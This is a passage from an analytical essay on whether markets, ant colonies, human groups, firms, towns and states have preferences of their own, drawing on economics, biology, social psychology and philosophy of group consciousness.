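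We can't treat these gaps as ties. If x tied with y and y tied with x+, then x would tie with x+, but both traders prefer x+. So we can't describe what the pair will do by giving each outcome a single number. Unlike the village, though, the pair tends to stay where it is and never goes round in a circle, so no outsider can charge it for returning to where it began.

The pair's choices depend on where it started, and Wentworth thinks the distribution of wealth has a similar effect in real markets. Suppose a share falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100. Nervous investors who sold at 50 are now poorer, and bold ones who bought from them are richer. The market may now fund a risky investment that it would not have funded before the fall, even though no investor's tastes have changed.

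Wentworth also showed that any set of preferences without cycles, over a finite number of outcomes, can be described as those of a committee whose members all have a veto. He suggested that a human mind may be such a committee. *Marginal Utility Matters* similarly argues that people can be of several minds about a trade-off without being irrational, and may then have no preference. But the fact that something can be described as a committee is not evidence that it has members. A market does have members, but it is doubtful that they all have a veto, since only the people who make a trade have to agree to it. A supermarket that opens in a small town may ruin the local grocer without needing his consent. The model fits a group of investors who compensate one another for any losses much better than it fits a whole economy.

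### A contract that fills the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. The traders in *Why Subagents?* could exchange goods but could not make contracts about future exchanges. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that this mattered, after a dispute that Soares retells in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that traders with joint preferences like these can both do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

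For example, suppose our two traders' market starts at x a quarter of the time and at y the rest of the time. It then gets one offer, which is to move to y if it is at x, or to x+ if it is at y. The first trader would normally veto the move from x to y, and the second would normally veto the move from y to x+. The table shows how often the market ends at each outcome and the traders' average utilities.

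| | x | y | x+ | First trader | Second trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.875 | 1.875 |
| The second gives it up with a chance of one in three | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.625 | 2.625 |

The second trader would reject the contract in the middle row. In the last row, the first trader gives up the veto for certain, while a random draw decides whether the second trader does. The market then ends at y as often as it did without a contract, because the cases that move from x to y offset those that move from y to x+. It ends at x+ a quarter of the time and never at x, so both traders gain on average.

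After the draw, the market also has a single ranking. If the second trader has given up the veto, the market ranks x+ above y and y above x. Otherwise it ranks x last and the other two equally. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that traders have a reason to keep making such contracts until the market has a utility function. It also suggests, half in jest, that if economists are right that markets don't have one, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

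This is a good argument about what traders would gain from contracts, but it isn't evidence that traders have signed any. Investors can sign and enforce some contracts cheaply, but the millions of people in an economy cannot all bargain with one another. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the argument assumes traders agree about which offers are likely to arrive. Bets or insurance might solve this problem when traders disagree, but nobody has shown that they always will. Some losses also cannot be compensated. If two castaways expect a boat with room for one, neither is likely to agree to give up his place, whatever the odds on other voyages.

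The traders also don't need a complete ranking to avoid waste. Suppose they are at x and can see that they will be offered y and then x+. They can agree to accept both offers this time and still have no settled preference between x and y. The contract in *Why Not Subagents?* is most useful to traders who can plan before trading starts but can't look ahead during it. The 2023 argument therefore shows only that a market can be consistent.

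### Programs that bid at random

A market can move goods to the people who will pay most for them, and it often looks as if something wants the goods to go there. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much intelligence this takes. They ran a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time and a trade happens when two offers meet, and then replaced the human traders with programs that made random offers. Buying programs could not offer more than the goods were worth to them, and selling programs could not ask for less than their costs.

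The *allocative efficiency* of such a market is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtain. The random programs came close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, and that the traders don't have to learn anything or even want a profit.

A small example shows why the limits on offers are so effective. One buyer values a lamp at 10 and another at 4, while one seller can make a lamp for 5 and another for 12. Within the limits, the only possible trade is between the first buyer and the first seller, for a gain of 5, and random offers will eventually produce it. Without limits, both buyers may end up with lamps. The lamps are then worth 14 to the buyers but cost 17 to make, so the group loses 3. In a larger market, the wrong people can sometimes trade even within the limits, but nobody can trade at a loss.

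Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that these limits aren't part of the auction. An auctioneer may reasonably stop buyers from offering more money than they have, but he doesn't know what a lamp is worth to them and has no reason to care. A person who never pays more than a thing is worth to them is showing a minimal kind of rationality. This rationality evidently matters, because programs without the limits did not reach efficient outcomes.

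Gjerstad and Shachat also compared how widely prices varied within a trading period and showed that the programs were much worse than people at finding a stable price.

| Traders | Typical standard deviation of prices |
| --- | --- |
| Random programs with limits | 8.53 |
| Human beings | 1.70 |
| Programs that learn from earlier offers | 1.74 |

The learning programs estimate how likely others are to accept each offer, then make the offer with the highest expected gain. So the auction and traders' refusal to lose money can explain most of the efficiency, but a steady price requires traders who notice what others are doing.

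*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the original simulations and found that the results depend crucially on a detail of the trading rules that nobody had noticed. This bears on whether the auction has an aim. If a rule change made trading less efficient, an agent that wanted efficiency would look for another way to get it, but an auction keeps following its rules until the people who run it change them.

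### Where the money goes

We can't tell from the traders' random offers what their prices will come to reflect over many years. From 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied whether markets shift wealth towards some traders, so that prices come to reflect those traders' opinions. This is a kind of selection that works by moving wealth between traders, so it doesn't require anyone to die or reproduce.

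Suppose that every day two traders can buy tickets that pay one coin if it rains and tickets that pay one coin if it doesn't. The true chance of rain is 60%. One trader believes this, and the other thinks it is 50%. They start with equal wealth, and each divides all their money between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to the chances they believe in. The price of a rain ticket is the average of their estimates, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 0.55 coins.

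If it rains, the first trader's share of the money rises from 50% to about 54.5%. If it stays dry, the share falls to about 44.4%. After 100 days, 60 of them wet, the first trader has about 88% of the money and a rain ticket costs 0.588. The trader with the better forecast now has more money to bet on it, even though the other trader hasn't been persuaded. In this simple case, the price changes exactly as one person's forecast would if that person started by giving each trader's opinion equal weight and then updated the weights using Bayes' rule.

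Traders' patience also affects prices. Suppose the first trader spends 5% of their wealth each day and the second spends only 2%. The second trader forecasts less accurately, but saves enough to own nearly everything eventually. The price of a rain ticket then settles near 0.50, which is wrong. For similar reasons, interest rates can come to reflect how willing the most patient savers are to wait.

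Blume and Easley found that accurate traders win reliably only if they are as patient as their rivals and people can trade on every contingency that matters. If some kinds of bet or insurance are missing, traders with false beliefs can survive and even take over. Selection may also be slow. If our two traders could bet only once a year, the price would take a century to move from 0.55 to 0.588, and by then the money would belong to their heirs, who might have different beliefs.

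If this process finishes, it could give a market a consistent ranking without any of the contracts in *Why Not Subagents?* When one kind of trader owns nearly everything, total demand nearly matches theirs. But the market would then get its preferences from those traders, much as a company run by one person gets its preferences from that person.

### What "the market prefers" can mean

When estate agents say that a city's market prefers flats to houses, they usually mean that builders can make more money from flats. Whether this is true does not depend on what any one buyer thinks, and builders can use it to predict what will sell next year. The claim describes what people will pay, given their tastes, their beliefs and how much money each of them has.

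Suppose a change in inheritance tax now moves money from single people to families with children. Houses become more profitable, and builders switch to them. The market's "preference" has reversed, although nobody's tastes have changed and neither the flats nor the houses have improved. This fits Hayek's view that a market's many ends have no common order of importance. We can still rely on the agents' statement for small changes over a few years, while the distribution of wealth stays roughly the same. But it gives us no reason to think that the market has a ranking of its own that it would try to satisfy if the money moved.

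The phrase is easier to defend when it refers to a forecast. If a rain ticket costs 0.588, we can say that the market thinks rain is more likely than not, and its forecast may be better than most of its members'. But while the price is equally informative to a farmer who wants rain and a hotel-keeper who dreads it, neither can learn from it whether the market wants rain.

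## Whether groups choose differently from their members, and whether their aims outlast them

The theorems about votes and markets prove that a group's choices can differ from its members', but they don't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers have given the same choice to groups and to individual members and compared the results.

### Ants choosing a nest

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small colonies that often have to move. In an experiment reported in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) offered them two nests, one darker and the other with a narrower entrance. The ants like both features, so neither nest was better in every way. Some ants also came across a decoy, a third nest that was unattractive. Isolated ants changed which of the first two nests they preferred depending on their experience of the decoy. Whole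 colonies kept the same preference whether or not the decoy was there.

The lone ants' mistake is common. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that adding a worse third kind of nectar can make honeybees and hummingbirds prefer one of two kinds that were equally tempting before. People make the same mistake when choosing consumer goods.

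Colonies avoid the mistake because of how they recruit. A scout that finds a possible nest inspects it and, if it is good enough, goes home and leads a nestmate there. The nestmate inspects the site herself and may then fetch others. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* explains that ants recruit faster to better sites, so the number of ants there grows faster. Once the number inside one nest reaches a threshold, which biologists call a *quorum*, the scouts stop leading nestmates one at a time and start carrying them, which is much quicker.

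Suppose one scout finds a good nest and another finds a poor one at the same moment. The number of ants doubles every 10 minutes at the good nest and every 20 minutes at the poor one, and the quorum is 16 ants. The good nest reaches its quorum after 40 minutes, when the poor one has only 4 ants. The colony chooses the poor nest only if ants find it more than 40 minutes before the good one. A decoy makes little difference, because an ant that has seen only one nest has nothing to compare it with. According to the review *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, the colony has often decided before any of its ants has visited enough nests to be misled by comparing them.

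Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, tested whether a colony needs individual ants to compare nests in order to choose between them. They glued a radio tag to every worker in six colonies and fitted two new nests, one good and one poor, with automatic doors. Once an ant had entered one nest, the door of the other no longer opened for her. Each colony also moved nests once with the doors open to every tagged ant.

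When the nests were far apart, all three colonies chose the good one under both conditions. When the nests were close together, colonies tended to split between them, and one colony split only when its ants could compare the nests. The median time to a decision was 38 minutes in both conditions. With six colonies, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy. The doors also prevented few comparisons, since only 13 of the 115 active ants visited both nests when they were free to. But that low number is also evidence that colonies seldom rely on comparison by single ants.

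Colonies and single ants also differ in speed. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found that a lone ant took longer to choose between two nests than to accept one, while a colony was faster when it had two nests to choose from. If an ant has to weigh one nest against the other, a second nest means more work. In a colony, the two nests are in a race that ends as soon as either wins. The same paper reports that lone ants choose fairly well between one good nest and one poor one, but choose more randomly when there are four of each. Colonies choose equally well in both cases.

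Groups don't always choose better than individuals. In Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, colonies did better than single ants at telling similar nests apart, but worse when the difference was easy to see. Recruitment can also make a group less consistent than its members. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, studied a mathematical model in which each individual is more likely to join an option the more others have joined it. Under one setting of the model, 96% ended up at the best option. Under another, they split 36%, 32% and 32% among three options. The best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so a group well tuned for two may choose badly among three, or the reverse. Nicolis and colleagues think *Temnothorax* colonies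 resist decoys because leading nestmates one at a time provides only weak feedback. In slime moulds, where feedback is strong, adding a worse food changes the preference between the others.

So a group's consistency depends on its procedure, much as the efficiency of Gode and Sunder's random bidders depended on the limits placed on their bids. A crowd choosing a restaurant by the length of the queue may behave more like the slime mould.

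A *Temnothorax* colony is nevertheless a good candidate for a group with preferences. It chooses consistently where its members don't, and it finds another nest when one is spoiled. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, even found a rough order of priorities. In two of their tests, ten colonies almost always took the darker nest, including one test in which the brighter nest had the taller cavity that earlier work suggested they would like. (When the nests differed only in height, the colonies went for the shorter one, so the experimenters may have been wrong about what ants like.)

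But the colony has no aim that its ants lack. The ants want a dark nest with a narrow entrance, and the colony is better than a lone ant at getting one. Sasaki and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because a worker rarely has to choose a home by herself.

### People in pairs and groups

Human groups seem at first to want different things from their members. In a typical experiment, two people play a game like the village shopkeepers' and choose whether to compete or cooperate. Two groups of three then play the same game, and each group must agree on its move. *Beyond the Group Mind*, a 2003 review by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, combined 130 comparisons of this kind and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals.

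Majority voting can't explain why groups compete more than individuals when most people would cooperate if they played alone. Suppose 30% of people would compete alone. If three people chosen at random take a majority vote, and each votes for what they would have done alone, the group competes only when at least two want to, which happens about 22% of the time. Voting should therefore make groups more cooperative. If groups compete more than 30% of the time, some members must be choosing differently in a group than they would alone.

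Wildschut and colleagues attribute the difference to fear and greed. People expect a group to be more hostile than a person, so they protect themselves by competing first. Members can also encourage one another to take the larger payoff and can share the blame for it. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. The difference was greater when the two sides' interests conflicted sharply, and smaller when the experimenter had the opponent return whatever treatment it received. It was also greater when the members made one joint decision than when each made their own, so group membership alone doesn't fully explain it.

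Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed a wider range of experiments by economists and concluded that groups come closer than individuals to the selfish, calculating players of game theory. One example is the *beauty contest*, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to half the average wins. If everyone picks at random, the average will be about 50, so a player should pick 25. But if everyone reasons this way and picks 25, the best pick is 12 or 13, and repeating the argument leads down to 0. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals, which suggests that they follow the argument further.

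Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012), a blog post by an editor of the journal that published the review, describes a second example. Psychologists tell people about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of people in early research chose it. Pairs and groups of three make the mistake less often than individuals.

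This improvement can happen without the group reasoning any better than its members. Suppose that 85% of people get the question wrong alone, and that a group gets it right whenever at least one member does, because that member can convince the rest. A pair will then be wrong 72% of the time (0.85²), and a group of three 61% (0.85³). To show that the group itself has better judgment, one would have to find error rates below these figures, not just below 85%.

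In the *trust game*, the first player can send money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to return. If both players were selfish, the first would send nothing and both would miss the gain. Conversable Economist reports that groups both send and return less than individuals, but Charness and Sutter's own notes in *Suggested further reading* are more mixed. In one experiment they describe, groups returned less but sent about as much. In another, groups sent clearly less and returned only slightly less. Their notes on other tasks are just as varied.

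| Task | Groups compared with individuals |
| --- | --- |
| Proposing how to split a sum that both sides lose if the other refuses | Demand about 10 percentage points more |
| Giving money to someone who has no say | No clear difference for pairs; almost 40% less for groups of three |
| Offering a wage and giving effort in return | Both lower if members chat by computer; effort higher if they talk face to face |
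| Choosing between lotteries | More cautious, less cautious or about the same, depending on the study |
| Obeying the rules of rational choice under risk | No systematic difference |
| Trading an imaginary asset | Smaller price bubbles when pairs trade |

The third row is hard to reconcile with the idea that a group has preferences of its own, because those preferences seem to change with how its members communicate. The fifth row is also a reason not to read too much into the ant results, since human groups don't reliably become more consistent than their members.

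Another experiment in the same notes bears on where the difference comes from. Matthias Sutter gave people a simple investment to make and had some of them decide alone on behalf of a group. They invested more than people who decided only for themselves, and about as much as groups that decided together. In that task, knowing that others would share the result was enough to change a person's choice, and group discussion added little. An individualist can easily explain this, because the person deciding now has other people to think about.

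### Polarisation

Discussion can also make people who already lean one way lean further that way, an effect called *group polarisation*. For "The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes" (1969), Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students for their opinions of General de Gaulle and of Americans, and then had small groups agree on a rating. The students mildly approved of de Gaulle and mildly disapproved of Americans at first, and discussion strengthened both views.

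One cause is that people hear new arguments. Three friends might be discussing whether a fourth should leave a safe job to start a business. They all know the same reason against it, and each knows two reasons in favour that the others haven't thought of. After they talk, all three know six reasons for and one against. Another cause is that people want to compare well with those around them, so someone who thought they were bolder than the rest of the group but finds they are only average may become bolder.

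The effect can be large. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman ran more than 500 mock juries for "Deliberating About Dollars" (2000). Each juror first wrote down how much a company should pay in punishment, and then the jury had to agree on a sum. In 27% of the juries, the sum was at least as high as the highest that any member had written down. Averaging the jurors' original opinions could not give that result, and a majority vote on them rarely would.

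Such a jury may not have wanted anything its members didn't, because the discussion could have changed the members' own minds. Asking them again in private afterwards would test this. Moscovici and Zavalloni did so with students and found that their own opinions had shifted too. Similarly, in one of the experiments with gifts of money, people who had been in a group that gave little went on to give less by themselves. In both cases, the members ended up broadly agreeing with their group.

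In List and Pettit's example, by contrast, the employees still oppose giving up the pay rise after the company has decided to do so. An experiment looking for such a gap between a group's decision and its members' views would have the group vote on connected questions, then compare the outcome with the members' private opinions. Most experiments on groups and individuals instead pose a single question and let the members talk until they agree, so they would be unlikely to find the gap even if it were common. They do show that individualists can't simply take people's preferences as fixed and add them up. To predict what a jury will award, for example, we need to know what the jurors will want after talking with each other.

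### A false norm in a dark room

A jury breaks up after one case, so any new opinions stay with its individual members. An aim that belongs to a group should persist after new members replace the old ones.

Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested something close to this in "The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture" (1961). They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. People who judged the distance alone said it moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell put newcomers in small groups with confederates, who worked for the experimenters and said it moved 15 or 16 inches. After every 30 judgments, one person left and a new one came in. The confederates left first, and soon everyone in the room was an ordinary participant who had never met them.

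The newcomers gave much higher estimates than people who judged alone, and they passed some of the exaggeration on. Traces of it lasted for four or five replacements after the last confederate had gone, and then the estimates returned to the level of people who judged alone. If each new generation keeps three quarters of the remaining error, a norm that starts 12 inches too high will be less than 3 inches too high after five generations.

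So a group can keep a belief for a while after everyone who introduced it has left. But this belief was about a distance, and nobody in the room was trying to preserve it. Each participant wanted to give a good answer and reasonably thought the others might know something. Their estimates moved back towards 4 inches because of what they saw for themselves, much as Sperber's copyists return to the star they already know how to draw. In later experiments with the same illusion, Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif (1976) found that the further a norm was from what people saw for themselves, the faster it disappeared.

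In "The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence" (1977), Lynne Zucker changed how long the norm lasted by changing only what she told participants. Some believed they were judging with another person. Others believed they were part of an organisation, and in one version the more experienced participant also had the title "Light Operator". The high estimates survived the replacement of participants much better in the organisation, and best of all when there was a title. Defenders of group agency can cite this result, since it suggests that offices help a group stay the same. An individualist can reply that a newcomer has more reason to trust somebody who seems to hold a post. The experiment can't separate these accounts, because the post works by changing what the newcomer thinks.

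### Leaders who died in office

The effect of replacing the head of a real government is harder to test, because voters, parties and plotters usually choose the moment. If growth improves after an election, the new leader may have caused it, or a recovery may already have been on the way when people voted. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005) by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths should have little to do with the economy. Jones and Olken compared each country's growth in the years before and after the death, and tested whether the difference was larger than the usual ups and downs would produce.

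The effect was larger in autocracies, especially those without parties or a legislature to restrain the leader. Jones and Olken found no clear effect in democracies. Their most famous case is China, where income per person grew about 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and more than 6% a year after he died in 1976.

The contrast is roughly what Pettit's account predicts. A leader's death should change a country little if its decisions go through a cabinet, a legislature and courts, but a lot if one man runs it. The finding for democracies also has more ordinary explanations. A prime minister may have too little influence over growth for a change to be noticeable, or the successor may come from the same party and want the same things. Growth is also a poor guide to aims, because two governments with opposite aims can have equal growth, and one government can pursue the same aim through a boom and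 a slump.

Even the evidence from autocracies can be disputed. William Easterly and Steven Pennings have argued that average growth during a leader's time in office is very weak evidence of what the leader contributed, because growth varies so much for other reasons. Their argument mainly counts against ranking individual leaders. Leaders as a group may still make some difference, which is all that Jones and Olken tried to show.

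China also shows why we have to say which aim we are testing before the leader dies, because an aim described broadly enough will survive any change of leader. Mao's successors had begun to dismantle collective farming within a few years of his death, so that aim evidently didn't outlast him by long. Someone could reply that the Communist Party's real aim was to stay in power, and that it has kept this aim ever since. That may be true, but nearly every ruling party has the same aim, and so do nearly all the people who run one.

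### Managers who changed firms

Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar asked in "Managing with Style" (2003) whether a firm's policies come from the firm or from its managers. They followed about 500 senior managers who had worked for at least two large American companies, spending at least three years at each. If a manager borrows heavily at one company and the next company also starts to borrow heavily when he arrives, the policy probably comes from him rather than from the company.

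They found many such habits, but how much the habits mattered depended on the decision. A company's identity, the year and its financial condition already accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in investment, leaving little for managers to explain. The same facts accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the number of other companies a firm bought, and adding the managers' identities raised this to more than a third. These figures suggest that how many companies a firm buys depends a good deal on who is in charge, while its rate of investment mostly doesn't. Steady investment need not mean that the firm has a fixed purpose, since some spending is necessary whoever is in charge, such as a railway's spending on replacement track.

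The design has a serious weakness because boards choose their managers. A board that has already decided to cut costs will look for someone known for cutting them, and the policy will then seem to have come from him. C. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in "Managers with and without Style" (2013) by looking at chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. After these departures, firms' policies changed no more than they normally do. They changed more than usual only after other kinds of departure, such as dismissals, which a board might well use to change policy.

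This is better evidence for List and Pettit's view than anything in the original study. It suggests that a firm's policy can survive the loss of its chief executive, and that the board often replaces the executive to suit the policy. But when a chief executive dies, the other managers, the shareholders, the customers and most of the directors remain, and their wishes could explain why little changes. A study that replaced the whole board at random would be more informative, but companies are unlikely to agree to one.

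### Violence in German towns

In "Persecution Perpetuated" (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied whether hatred of Jews persisted in particular German towns over six centuries, during which everyone was replaced many times. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many people accused the Jews of poisoning wells. In many towns their neighbours murdered them, but in other towns with Jewish residents they did not. Voigtländer and Voth took a sample of more than 300 towns where Jews had lived in the fourteenth century and compared these two groups in the twentieth.

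Attacks on Jews in the 1920s happened in about 8% of the towns where people had killed Jews during the plague and about 1% of those where they had not. The first group of towns also had more votes for the Nazi Party in 1928, more deportations of Jews, more attacks on synagogues, and more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The percentages are based on only about twenty attacks, but the other measures show the same pattern.

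Of the studies here, this one comes closest to a case in which both the people and their incentives changed. From the fifteenth century many German towns expelled their Jews, and some had no Jewish residents for hundreds of years. During that time nobody in those towns could have gained from persecuting Jews, for example by escaping a debt, yet the difference between towns survived. Parents probably taught antisemitism to their children, and local customs may have helped preserve it. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf, where the townspeople murdered the Jews in 1338, held a yearly pilgrimage linked to the massacre until 1992.

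Critics have questioned both what the plague massacres show and whether local antisemitism stayed fixed afterwards. Theresa Finley and Mark Koyama argued in "Plague, Politics, and Pogroms" (2018) that the killings were worst where several authorities competed for power, since no single ruler had both the means and the motive to protect the Jews and the taxes they paid. If so, a massacre in 1349 is evidence of weak government as well as hatred, and a town's position in a fragmented region might have had other lasting effects. Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali found in 2019 that the map of German antisemitism shifted after the Reformation. Hostility grew in Protestant areas, where Christians could now lend money at interest and competed with Jewish lenders. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed local tradition, though such a tradition could still have persisted beneath the change.

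A statistical objection to all such studies is that neighbouring towns tend to be alike in soil, religion, trade and much else, so three hundred towns don't provide three hundred independent pieces of evidence. Morgan Kelly's "The Standard Errors of Persistence" (2019) showed that many published links between the distant past and the present were little stronger than links he could produce with artificial data in which nearby places resembled each other. Voigtländer and Voth guarded against this partly by comparing nearby towns with each other, so the objection is less damaging to their study than to comparisons across whole continents.

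They also found that the link was weaker in towns with a lot of long-distance trade and in those that grew quickly through immigration. In Hanseatic trading ports such as Hamburg and Lübeck, there was little sign of it. The hatred seems to have become less common as people from elsewhere moved in, as we would expect if families had been passing it on. If it had belonged to the town the way a policy belongs to a company, newcomers should have adopted it, as new employees adopt the company's rules. So where the hatred lasted, it was an attitude that many residents held and taught, and it needed no town council or other collective body to hold it for them.

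## Whether a collective needs a mind to have preferences

When a medieval town council expelled its Jewish residents, many of the people who voted for the policy felt hatred. We can say that both the council and its members wanted the Jews gone. The members felt this desire, but it is far from obvious that the council felt anything.

The chess program has preferences in the *functional* sense. In the *felt* sense, a preference is a desire that someone experiences, like a thirsty person's desire for water. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, Pettit's co-author List (2018) accepts that groups have functional preferences and can even be aware of things. The FBI, for example, is aware of a fact if it explicitly holds the fact to be true and can use and report it. But List doubts that groups have *phenomenal consciousness*, which a thing has if there is something it is like to be that thing,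 and so he doubts that they feel their preferences.

Some disputes about collectives are therefore only about what "want" means. One person may say that a ministry can't want anything because it feels nothing, while another says that it can because it makes new plans when the old ones fail. Both may be right about the ministry. The 2022 claim that systems work against their members requires only the second, functional sense. Whether any collective also feels its preferences is a separate and much harder question.

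### Rabbits, aliens and the United States

Most people assume that states feel nothing. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists aren't entitled to assume this. Materialists think we are conscious because of the way our matter is organised, and not because we have souls. His argument has five steps:

1. Rabbits are conscious, because their bodies and brains are a lot like ours.
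2. Aliens that behaved very much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies were quite different.
3. Such aliens could consist of separate parts, so a group can be conscious.
4. Rabbits show that consciousness doesn't require much intelligence, so a rather stupid group can be conscious.
5. The United States is at least that intelligent, and it has the features that materialists usually think make brains conscious.

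He supports the third step with two invented species. Supersquids have most of their brain in a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send off to hunt while light signals keep the brain working as a whole. Antheads look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons, and they appreciate Shakespeare even though none of the insects has heard of him.

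For the fifth step, Schwitzgebel compares the quantity of information in a human brain and in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one 300th of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. It uses its information too, and Schwitzgebel doubts that a hamster does so any better. For example, the army goes around mountains, the Census Bureau counts the population, and the State Department tells other countries the government's positions.

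People who deny that a country could be conscious look for something that brains have and countries lack. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness needs very fast, synchronised signals between neurons. Schwitzgebel replies that we would then have to deny consciousness to an alien that behaved as we do but thought more slowly. Requiring neurons would likewise exclude an alien that behaved as we do but had none.

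Others deny that a conscious being can have conscious beings as its parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated this in the 1960s for creatures that feel pain, because he thought it absurd that a swarm of bees could feel a single pain. Ned Block replied with a story in which tiny conscious creatures take over the work of your neurons. Under Putnam's rule, you would stop being conscious, though you would still say you were. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower rule that applies only when the conscious parts stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers that this rule seems ad hoc and may not exclude real groups. It also makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members.

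David Chalmers suggested a more promising objection, though he did not endorse it. When a country does something clever, most of the cleverness may be in its people's heads, and the connections between them may add little. If two little people sat inside a mammoth and steered it by talking to each other, we would probably not count the mammoth as a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit may notice a snake in a similar way, with one part of its brain recognizing the snake and passing on the result. He adds that 300 million people exchange far more information than two.

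Another difficulty is that the steps rely on different kinds of evidence. We think rabbits have feelings because their bodies are like ours, and we would believe the aliens because they could tell us about their experiences. The United States doesn't have a rabbit's brain, and its spokespeople have never reported an experience that belonged to the country alone. Schwitzgebel tries to connect the two kinds of evidence with squidbits, scattered creatures about as clever as rabbits. But squidbits resemble supersquids as rabbits resemble us, so the supersquids' reports would be evidence about squidbits too. We have nothing comparable for the United States. The argument gives more support to the claim that some scattered group could be conscious than to the claim that the United States is, and Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given grounds for believing his conclusion or only a challenge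 to materialists.

### Integrated information

List bases his doubt on *integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed. According to this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another, and a number called Φ (phi) measures this dependence. In the simplified version that List uses, we divide the system into two parts, set one part at random, and see how uncertain that makes the next state of the other. We then swap the roles of the two parts, repeat the procedure, and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division whose parts depend on each other least, allowing for their size.

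Two switches that each reverse their own position have a Φ of 0, because neither affects the other. If each copies the other's position instead, setting either one at random makes the other's next state uncertain by one bit, so Φ is 2. But a ring of a hundred switches, each copying the one on its left, also has a Φ of 2, because if we cut the ring into halves, each half depends on the other for the next state of just one switch. So a system can be large and pass a lot of information around without being highly integrated, which is a problem for Schwitzgebel's comparison of quantities.

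Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to produce no consciousness, and its parts appear to be less integrated. A magnetic pulse to the cortex produces a complex, widespread response in conscious people, but a local or uniform one in people who have lost consciousness.

List gives three reasons to expect an organisation to have a low Φ. Its departments depend more on their own staff than on one another. If part of its board started acting at random, the rest could carry on fairly sensibly. Most of the information processing happens inside individual people. He concludes that a company or a state has far less consciousness than a mouse, if it has any.

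List's second reason is doubtful, because Φ measures how much the parts affect one another, not how well they cope. A director may cope with a colleague who talks nonsense by completely changing her own plans, in which case the colleague has affected her strongly. No one can yet calculate Φ for a company or a human brain, so List's comparison is only an informed guess. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that he rejects group consciousness too quickly, because groups can in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their experience would probably be very different from ours.

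Tononi's theory also includes an *exclusion postulate*, which says that when one system is part of another, only the more integrated of them is conscious. This would rule out conscious companies, since people are presumably more integrated than the companies they work for. Schwitzgebel points out that the postulate also has the odd consequence that an election could make voters unconscious. With enough questions on the ballot, the electorate might become more integrated than any voter's brain. A single postal vote could be enough to cross that threshold and make every voter unconscious, even though they would all keep talking as before.

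Alexander Wendt asked whether states might be conscious. Adam Lerner later argued, in *What's it like to be a state?* (2021), that students of international relations can use the idea without settling whether it is true. He says that states integrate complex information and respond as if to felt experience, in ways that we can't reduce to individuals. *A state of mind is a contagious thing*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, objects that we don't judge from outward behaviour alone whether something acts deliberately. If we learned that a figure was an animatronic puppet, we would stop treating its movements as choices, even if they looked the same. Lerner's evidence also fits the functional sense better than the felt one, because a state that felt nothing could still pass new laws and go to war after a terrorist attack.

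### What a felt preference would change

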